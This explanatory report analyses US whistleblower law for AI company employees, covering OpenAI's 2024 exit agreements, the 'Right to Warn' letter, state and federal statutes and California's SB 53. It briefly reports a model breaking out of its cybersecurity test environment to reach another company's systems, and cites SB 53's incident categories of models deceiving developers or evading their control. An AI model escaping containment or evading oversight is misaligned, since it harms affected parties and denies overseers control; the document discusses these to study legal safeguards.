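# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees: what the law covers and what internal reporting systems must do

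## What does whistleblowing at an AI company involve?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who could act on it. At an AI company, the report may concern an ordinary offence such as fraud. It may also concern the technology, for example a model that gives usable help with a cyberattack, or a safety test that managers cancelled to meet a launch date. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) observes that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to recognise its risks. Governments could learn about those risks in other ways, such as outside audits or incident reports, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, the United States had mostly not made these mandatory.

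A worker can raise a concern in three ways. An internal report goes to a channel within the company, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee. An external report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. Public disclosure means telling the press or the public. If an engineer has test results showing that a model is dangerous, her legal position depends on whether she sends them to the board, a government agency or a newspaper, because many statutes protect a report only when it goes to a recipient they list.

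A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is any harm an employer does to a worker because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion or threats.

These rules matter a great deal in the United States because most employees there work "at will", which means either side may end the job at any time, without giving a reason, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. If a researcher complains about a cancelled test and no law makes her complaint a protected disclosure, the company can usually dismiss her for it openly. If a law does protect the complaint, the company can still give another reason for dismissing her, and the two sides then argue about which reason is true, as they did after OpenAI dismissed safety staff in 2024 and 2026.

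### Contracts and equity

Only current employees can be dismissed, but contracts can also restrict people who have left. Two kinds come up often in whistleblowing. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the critic reveals nothing confidential. A former employee bound by both who publishes an internal test result without comment breaches the non-disclosure agreement, but perhaps not the non-disparagement agreement. Calling the company reckless on the basis of newspaper reports alone would breach only the non-disparagement agreement.

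Non-disclosure agreements are routine in the technology industry. IT Brew (2024) cites a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by TeamBlind, an anonymous social network for employees, in which over 15% said such an agreement had silenced them. People who join an anonymous network to discuss their employers are probably not a representative sample, so the figure is rough.

AI companies also have power over their staff through equity, meaning shares or similar units whose value follows that of the company. A grant of equity vests in portions, typically over several years, and an employee who leaves keeps only the portions that have vested. If the company is not listed on a stock market, she cannot sell her vested equity until the company arranges an opportunity, usually a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff. The company therefore keeps some power over pay she has already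 earned, even after she leaves.

The sums are unusual even for Silicon Valley. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, drew on the Wall Street Journal for the figure in the title, which covers about 4,000 employees in 2025. It is roughly six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google around the time that company went public. (A few very large grants can pull an average up, so the typical employee may have received a good deal less.)

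Employees can wait a long time before they are able to sell equity on this scale. For *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Ho held about $700,000 in shares, a "huge proportion" of his wealth, and could not sell them until after a stock-market listing and the lock-up period that follows it. He had just publicly told his former colleagues that the leading AI companies were overvalued, so locked equity does not silence everyone. Ho worried that the market might mark his shares down, but until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to worry that the company would take theirs away.

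### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces several of the clauses. Signatories promised not to disparage the company to any third party and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". If they broke these promises, they were liable for all damages OpenAI might incur. In the version for people who had joined the company's equity scheme, which one former employee dates to after 2019, OpenAI also threatened to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign, or to make it unsellable. Employers often offer departing employees extra money to sign, but OpenAI was threatening to withhold pay they had already earned.

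Daniel Kokotajlo refused to give up his right to criticise OpenAI when he resigned in April 2024. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and he told his team when he resigned that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He told the New York Times, in a story that the NZ Herald republished, that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. TIME puts the amount at about $2 million; some disagreement is to be expected because units in a private company have no market price. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

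Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the agreements public in May 2024. According to her description, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for life, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. The second term explains how the practice could go on for years without attracting attention, since people outside could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed.

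OpenAI retreated within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the threat should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Four days later Vox published leaked papers, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. His signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though he may not have read every clause. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May to say it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and apologised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that former employees were released from the obligation unless it was mutual,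 meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. In the comments, Piper disagreed with the suspicion that many had not been released. She had been in touch with many former employees and knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, apart from the mutual cases. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive the email, but they could get a release by asking for one. Her evidence seems better than a count of public statements, because released employees may not have been free to say so. One of them explained in the same comments that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and that they had to ask permission before mentioning the agreement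 or the release.

It is less clear how much the non-disparagement clause had kept people silent. Another former employee who had signed the agreement wrote that financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had since received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. This person thought other pressures mattered more: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the company's informal power to make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and a wish to be a neutral expert and not a campaigner. That is one person's account, but the point about confidentiality doesn't depend on it. OpenAI kept its non-disclosure agreements when it dropped the more scandalous non-disparagement clause, and they are the more important restriction because they cover internal information, which is most of what a safety researcher could usefully report.

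OpenAI's change of policy did not alter the law. Bullock and Arnold point out that another AI company could still offer its staff a similar contract. A court might refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of being sued can deter someone from speaking out even if they would have won. Later in 2024, whistleblowers raised the legal question in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets.

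### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the retreat, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

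The signatories made four requests of AI companies:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and do not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
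4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go to the public.

Much here depends on the difference between trade secrets and other confidential information. Saunders, one of the signatories, describes trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a company's systems work that would let a competitor replicate them. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, so it includes trade secrets but also internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. On these definitions, the design of a new training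 method is a trade secret, while a memo recording that managers skipped a safety test is confidential but would not help a competitor build anything. Some cases are harder to classify. A detailed account of how a model evades its safeguards might alert the public and also reveal something about how the model was built. Companies do have a real interest in protecting technical secrets, and Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled staff pass such secrets to competitors.

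OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Some researchers reject the fears behind the letter altogether. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, contrasts Kokotajlo's estimate of a 70% chance that advanced AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity with the view of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that people with such worries have a distorted view of reality. The four requests do not depend on who is right. An employee who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could still want a safe way to report that a model had failed a test.

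The letter's central claim is that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated. Legislation tends to come after the technology it governs. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until courts ruled on it. By then, successors with slightly different technology had appeared. After a disaster at an AI company, a prosecutor might find some broad criminal statute that fits what the company did, but an employee has to decide whether to report before then. If her protection depends on whether the conduct was illegal, she risks her job on a legal question that no court has answered.

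A more recent case illustrates the same difficulty. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, her protection under current US law would have been unclear. They are arguing for new legislation, but their example is fair. Statutes forbid breaking into another company's computers, but before the break-in the employee would have had only a risk to report.

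### Three sample reports

How far the signatories were right depends on the statute and the country. To compare the laws, this report applies each one to the same three hypothetical cases. In each case, an employee of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) learns something through her ordinary work, has documents to support it, and reports it honestly.

In report A, the company breaks an existing statute in a way that isn't specific to AI. For example, the employee discovers that executives are deceiving investors about the company's finances.

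In report B, the company violates its own safety framework, the published document that sets out how it will test for severe risks and respond to them. The company promised in it to test for dangerous biological capabilities before every major release, but it is behind schedule and releases the model without the test. Whether this is illegal depends on whether a statute requires the company to follow its framework, or whether a regulator could treat the broken promise as deceiving customers or investors.

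In report C, the company does something lawful that a researcher reasonably believes could kill many people. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, with a little manipulation by the user, will plan and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, and releases the model. The case resembles a hypothetical by Bullock and Arnold, in which the company also misrepresents the test results in public. Report C leaves that out because a false public statement might itself be illegal, which would make the case more like report A. The company in report C has told no lies, run every test it promised and broken no statute. The researcher may turn out to be wrong about the deaths. She has only a well-founded belief that the release is dangerous, and the documents that led her to it.

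## Which reports does general US law protect, and where does it stop?

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated for one industry or subject at a time. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a paper by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the examples of railroad workers, who may report breaches of rail-safety law; food-industry workers, who have comparable rights; and employees in general, who may file complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Congress has passed no such statute for AI workers, although a bill is pending. These workers have to rely on securities law and the law of the state where they work.

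Judges have also created some protection. The details vary by state, but employers typically may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and a court might well find that punishing a warning about public safety does so. The Institute says that even with a lawyer's help, it is often hard to predict how a court will apply this rule to particular facts. An engineer who relies on it may learn whether the law protected her only after she has lost her job and sued. Statutes offer more certainty, and the four most relevant here are one from California, two federal ones and one from New York.

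### California Labor Code § 1102.5

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to certain recipients. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. Most companies that train frontier models are headquartered in California, and the Institute calls this section the most important existing protection for their staff.

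CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a Californian state university, reproduces the definition of an employee as any person employed by a private or public employer. A self-employed specialist who tests a model for the company doesn't obviously fit. An agency worker may have a stronger claim to protection, because the section also binds a "client employer", roughly a business that uses workers from a labour contractor.

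The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety staff such as evaluators, who are paid to tell their managers about bad test results. Without that clause, the company could argue that an evaluator who reported bad results was only doing her work. The company also may not punish an employee because it suspects that she is about to report something. A later employer also may not punish her for a report she made at a previous job, which is useful in an industry where people move among a handful of companies.

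To be protected, a report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body conducting an inquiry, a person with authority over the employee, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. A head of safety who can order the missing test qualifies, but a friend on another team or a journalist does not. The company's board presumably has authority over everyone who works there, though the section does not mention boards. The wording less clearly covers an outside firm that runs a hotline for the company.

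California's whistleblower law has protected internal reports only since 2013. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (Liu, 2023), a California Supreme Court judgment, explains that the original 1984 law protected only reports to government. In that case, a bartender told the owner of a nightclub that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeal court ruled that she had "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew he had not paid her. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employee can disclose a violation to someone who already knows about it.

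The same situation could easily arise at an AI company. A researcher would often complain first to the manager who cancelled a safety test, and on the appeal court's reading she could have lost her protection by doing so. The ruling also helps employees who raise a problem that a colleague has already reported.

An employee can have "reasonable cause to believe" something and still be mistaken, even about the law. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, describes a case in which an employee complained about pay under a statute that forbids disparities only if they are based on gender, race or ethnicity. A jury found for the employee, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because the employee had misunderstood the statute. An appeals court reversed the judge and held that § 1102.5 protects a reasonable belief even if it is wrong.

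The employee must still reasonably believe that the company has broken a law. A well-founded fear that people will die is not enough on its own, so she has reason to ask a lawyer which statute might apply and to name it in her report.

Section 1102.5 has two other limits. It does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a detailed safety evaluation may well contain some. The statutory penalty is also small by the industry's standards, at most $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee. A court can add her lawyer's fees, and other remedies are possible. In the nightclub case, the state's Labor Commissioner proposed that the owner pay the bartender's lost wages and give her back her job. For someone with as much company equity as Ho, the amount recovered would depend largely on whether a court counted lost equity among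 her losses.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and listed companies

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Its whistleblower section applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, mostly companies with shares on a stock exchange. It also covers any subsidiary whose results the parent includes in its consolidated accounts.

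Until this year, that left out several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because they were private. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, were already publicly traded. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI was still private when Ho left in July.

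Anthropic's listing therefore gave its employees a federal protection they had not had before. Locked equity also became slightly less of a constraint on them, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, though most existing holders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days.

An employee of a company that is still private might be able to argue that the Act covers her employer if it supplies a listed company, because the Act also forbids a listed company's contractors and subcontractors to retaliate against employees. But this interpretation is disputed, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

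Sarbanes-Oxley covers a narrower range of subjects than § 1102.5. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it breaks an SEC rule or a federal law on fraud against shareholders. A report that an executive invented revenue figures clearly qualifies, but a report of a skipped safety test is harder to bring under the statute. If a listed developer has told investors that it tests every major release for biological risks, skipping the test may make that statement misleading, and an employee could report it on that basis. The report would be covered because of what the company told investors, regardless of how dangerous it was to skip the test.

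An employee may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. The list does not include state agencies, so a California employee who takes evidence of fraud to the state's attorney general has to rely on state law.

An employee has only 180 days after the retaliation, or after she learned of it, to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the filing, she can generally take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

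### Dodd-Frank and *Digital Realty v. Somers*

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers employees better terms than Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who wins can recover double her lost pay. She has years to sue, and can go to federal court without first complaining to the Secretary of Labor. The Act also covers private companies. They sell shares to investors too, so an OpenAI employee who told the SEC that executives had deceived those investors could be protected even though Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to her employer.

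To get these terms, she must report to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this in 2018 in a case brought by Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a property company. According to Middle Tennessee State University's case summary, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the company fired him after he reported possible securities violations to senior management. He had not filed a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within the 180 days, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. Two lower courts accepted his claim, with some support from a 2011 SEC rule that extended Dodd-Frank's protection to people who reported only to their employer.

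All nine justices ruled against Somers and rejected the SEC's rule. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", and Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision* (2018) reports that the Court found this definition unambiguous. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) also quotes the Court's description of the program's core objective, which is "to motivate people who know of securities law violations to tell the SEC".

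Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank protects an employee from retaliation only if she reports to the SEC first. Suppose an engineer finds evidence of investor fraud on Monday, tells the chief financial officer on Tuesday and loses her job on Wednesday. If she writes to the SEC on Thursday, Dodd-Frank does not cover the dismissal. If she had written on Monday evening, she would already have been a whistleblower under the Act when she spoke to the chief financial officer. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), written by a law firm that advises companies, warned that employees might skip internal reporting and go straight to the SEC.

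The strength of this incentive depends on what other protection she has. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley covers her conversation with the chief financial officer, and in California, § 1102.5 covers it even at a private company. Under either law she would still have a claim, but without Dodd-Frank's better remedies. The incentive is strongest at a private company in a state with weak protection, where she might have no statutory protection for an internal report. She can also report internally and to the SEC on the same day, which keeps Dodd-Frank's protection and still gives the company a chance to fix the problem.

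Most safety concerns have nothing to do with securities, so Dodd-Frank doesn't protect employees who report them. For example, an employee who tells the SEC that a model helps with bioweapons isn't protected unless the company has also misled investors about it.

### New York Labor Law § 740

New York protects a report about a danger even if the company has broken no law. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers an employee who reports an activity, policy or practice that she "reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until recently, the law required both a violation and a danger that resulted from it, as shown in the marked-up text of *NY A05144*, a New York State Assembly bill from the 2021–2022 session. The current law requires only one of them.

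The New York statute also covers more people. Its definition of an employee includes former employees and individual independent contractors, so the self-employed tester who would struggle to qualify in California probably qualifies in New York. She can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress and its members, courts, regulators and the police. Both states also protect workers who refuse to take part in an activity, but in California the activity must be illegal, while an engineer in New York can refuse to work on a release that she reasonably considers dangerous.

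Before reporting to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The law makes exceptions if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. The last exception probably applies to report C, because the company has seen the evaluation and decided to release the model anyway.

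An employee in New York who suspects securities fraud has to satisfy two statutes that treat the order of reporting differently. Section 740 requires her to tell the company before she tells the government, but Dodd-Frank does not protect her if the company dismisses her before she reports to the SEC. If no exception to § 740's requirement applies, she could report to the SEC first to secure Dodd-Frank protection and accept that § 740 may not protect that report.

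The phrase "substantial and specific" also excludes some warnings. The pending federal bill uses the same phrase, and Bullock and Arnold expect it to leave out fears of highly speculative future harms. A researcher's test results showing a model planning an attack on a power grid are specific, but her sincere belief that the whole enterprise will end badly probably is not.

The Institute points to a law in Illinois, similar to New York's, that protects any employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. California, where most of the AI companies are, has no equivalent in § 1102.5.

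### What contracts cannot forbid

American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless that would violate an important public policy. A right to report protects employees less if their company can make them give it up, and the four statutes differ in how well they prevent this. Sarbanes-Oxley is the clearest. It bars any agreement or condition of employment from waiving the employee's rights, and it voids any advance agreement to take disputes over those rights to private arbitration. New York's § 740 has no comparable clause.

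Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations to the listed recipients, but it does not mention contracts. The Institute thought the same wording in an early version of SB 53, California's AI statute, probably would not cover an individual non-disclosure agreement that wasn't part of a broader company policy. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements were standard forms, so they would have been easier to describe as a policy than a contract negotiated with one person would be.

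A separate rule, SEC Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, as Debevoise explains in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). A company can therefore break the rule without suing anyone. The rule applies to "any person", so private companies must obey it too.

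In 2024, lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC, arguing that the company's agreements broke the SEC's rule because they made no exception for reports to the SEC. The complaint looks plausible from what is known of the agreements, which barred criticism to any third party. On its face, that would include a government agency. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not acted on the complaint. Debevoise, a law firm, observed in March 2026 that the SEC had given less priority to enforcing the rule under the current administration, but the firm still advised companies to check that their severance agreements and even their training materials comply.

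An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given her immunity if she discloses it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". An engineer can therefore give a prosecutor an internal file that proves fraud, even if it contains trade secrets. The immunity does not apply if she gives the same file to a newspaper, or if she sends the government a file about a danger that she knows to be lawful.

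Immunity also prevents only a successful lawsuit over her disclosure of the secret. It does not by itself stop the company from dismissing her. In California she could challenge a dismissal under § 1102.5, but the company could respond that the section does not apply to action against employees who violate trade-secret confidentiality. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument against someone who had lawfully disclosed the secret to a prosecutor in confidence. An employee can reduce the risk by leaving out technical details that the recipient doesn't need.

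### The three sample reports under these laws

The table assumes that the law covers the employee's state or kind of company, and the recipient of her report.

| Does the law protect her? | Report A: executives deceive investors | Report B: the company skips a promised safety test | Report C: a lawful but dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5 | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes that the broken promise violates a law | No, unless she reasonably but mistakenly believes that it is illegal |
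| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, at a listed company | Only if she reasonably believes that it amounts to fraud or breaks an SEC rule | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Yes, once she has told the SEC | Only if it involves a securities violation and she has told the SEC | No |
| New York § 740 | Yes | If she reasonably believes that it is illegal, or can point to a specific danger | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific |

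Report A is well protected everywhere, and an employee who makes it can often choose between two or three laws. Protection for Report C depends almost entirely on where the employee works. A researcher with the same test results would probably have a claim in New York but probably not in San Francisco, unless a California court allowed one on public policy grounds.

Protection for report B is the least predictable. If a statute such as SB 53 requires the company to follow its safety framework, § 1102.5 protects the report without being amended. Under New York's rule about dangers, the employee may struggle to show a specific danger, because the company never ran the test and nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. She could be less protected than the researcher in report C, whose company did run its tests.

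### The gaps in subject, person, recipient and remedy

The largest gap is that three of the four laws protect a report only if the employee can connect it to a violation of law. The "Right to Warn" letter claimed that existing protections focus on illegal activity. That was right for California and federal securities law but too broad for the whole country, since New York and Illinois protect reports of some lawful dangers.

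Other gaps depend on who the whistleblower is. Section 1102.5 may not cover self-employed contractors. Its coverage of former employees is also unclear, because it forbids a new employer to punish someone for an earlier report but does not address people who first report after leaving. The Institute is particularly worried about outside testers and auditors, who are well placed to notice a new risk but may not be employed by anyone the law covers.

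A report can go unprotected because of who receives it, even when its subject and the person making it qualify. None of the four statutes lists the press or an independent research group as a recipient. No general statute therefore supports the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter, that companies should not punish people who go public after other processes have failed. The statutes also differ on which government recipients count. A letter to a single member of Congress counts under Sarbanes-Oxley and § 740, but its status is less clear in California because § 1102.5 refers to agencies and to public bodies conducting an inquiry.

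Under these laws, an employee can get a remedy only after she has suffered some loss, and she must then win a dispute over why the company acted. She could win her case in full two years after the release she tried to prevent. New York allows punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or maliciously, but a court there may also order her to pay the company's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact. None of these laws requires the agency that receives her report to do anything about the model.

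### How much California law already covers

In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued that, despite these gaps, AI workers do not need a new statute for every kind of report. The group, which Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed to advise on frontier AI, had surveyed existing whistleblower law without mentioning § 1102.5. Bullock and Arnold noted that this section already protects Californian employees who report violations of any law, inside the company or to the government. They wrote that a new statute protecting AI workers only when they reported violations would "likely be redundant".

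This argument is hard to dispute for report A in California, but it is weaker for developers elsewhere. Repeating an existing right may also help. The Institute suggests that an employee whom § 1102.5 already covers might be more likely to come forward if she saw news of a statute that clearly described her situation. That is plausible, since a right won't encourage people who don't know about it, but the Institute offers no evidence of how large the effect would be.

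Bullock and Arnold also opposed the draft's apparent suggestion to close the gap by protecting reports of lawful dangers only where the company had violated its own policies. This would protect report B but not report C, and a company could reduce its exposure by promising less in its safety framework. They instead recommended a test based on the seriousness of the danger, using wording from the law that covers federal employees, who may already report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

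## What do laws and bills written for AI workers add?

On 29 September 2025, California went some way towards what Bullock and Arnold had proposed by enacting SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Unlike § 1102.5, it protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. But the text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this protection to employees with particular jobs and to disasters on a very large scale.

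SB 53 also requires developers to publish information about severe risks, and the largest developers must follow their own safety frameworks. Whistleblowers can report breaches of these transparency rules.

### Who is a "covered employee"?

The whistleblower rules bind every frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They protect a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

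1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
2. A catastrophic risk, which the Act defines separately, leads to actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

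An evaluator who checks whether models help with biological weapons clearly qualifies. An engineer who guards the model weights probably does too, but a recruiter or product manager probably doesn't. The definition is less clear about a researcher who works on making models more capable. She might be the first to notice that a model is deceiving its overseers, but dealing with that may be someone else's job. The company writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who qualifies.

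The definition in SB 53 does not mention contractors, former employees or the staff of outside testing firms. The Institute for Law & AI's worry about outside testers therefore applies to SB 53 as much as to the older laws.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any colleague with that authority. A compliance officer who deals only with financial matters might not count under SB 53, because he is not a covered employee.

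### Which dangers count?

SB 53 protects a covered employee's report if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of the transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

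The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

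These conditions exclude some serious dangers. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and can contribute to mental health crises. Even if an employee had evidence that a chatbot had contributed to a hundred deaths in this way, the deaths would be a hundred separate incidents, and probably none would involve any of the three behaviours.

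Report C, the lawful but dangerous release, is a closer case. The researcher tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she is a covered employee, and an attack on a power grid could plausibly do enough damage. But expert-level help with a weapon does not include help with a cyberattack, so she has to show that the model would act without meaningful human oversight. She has a good argument if the user only has to trick the model once, after which it plans and carries out the attack alone, but the same attack could fall outside the Act if the user has to direct every step. Her test records would show how much the user has to do, and she needs only a reasonable belief.

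The whistleblower rules are broader than the transparency rules in one respect. They cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size. They can therefore apply to a small model that helps with bioweapons.

### When a company breaks its own safety framework

SB 53 settles most of the uncertainty about report B, in which the company skips a safety test it promised. The law requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The term covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Attorney General can sue a developer that does not comply for up to $1 million per violation. Skipping the promised biological test therefore violates state law, and a covered employee can report it as a violation.

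Her colleagues can too, because SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations of the Act under § 1102.5. A product manager who learns that the company skipped the test is legally protected if she reports it to any government agency, even though safety isn't her job. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore makes little difference to report B. It matters much more for report C, because § 1102.5 does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

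A developer can break some promises without violating the Act. Smaller frontier developers do not have to follow a framework. Large developers do, but the duty concerns catastrophic risk, so a promise about children's safety would probably fall outside it.

The company can also change its promises. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The company in report B might therefore drop the test from its framework, release the model, and announce the change a few weeks later. A court might not accept this, and the company would have to defend the decision in public. But if this worked, an employee who objected would have no violation to report and no test results showing that the model was dangerous.

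The Act requires a company's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. It mostly leaves the company to decide how much to promise. Companies could therefore still reduce their exposure by promising less, as Bullock and Arnold warned.

### Gagging contracts and notices

SB 53 explicitly covers contracts, which closes the gap the Institute found in an early version. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects. The developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents the employee from making a report protected by § 1102.5, such as telling a prosecutor about fraud.

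These rules would have outlawed only part of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements. OpenAI could not have stopped its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, at least while they were still employees. It could still have forbidden them to criticise the company in a newspaper, because the press is not on the list of recipients. The ban on contracts that prevent protected reports also does not cover employees outside the definition.

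The company must tell employees about these rights. It can display a notice in the workplace at all times, give the same notice to new covered employees, and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. An annual notice reaches them more reliably than the news coverage that the Institute had in mind.

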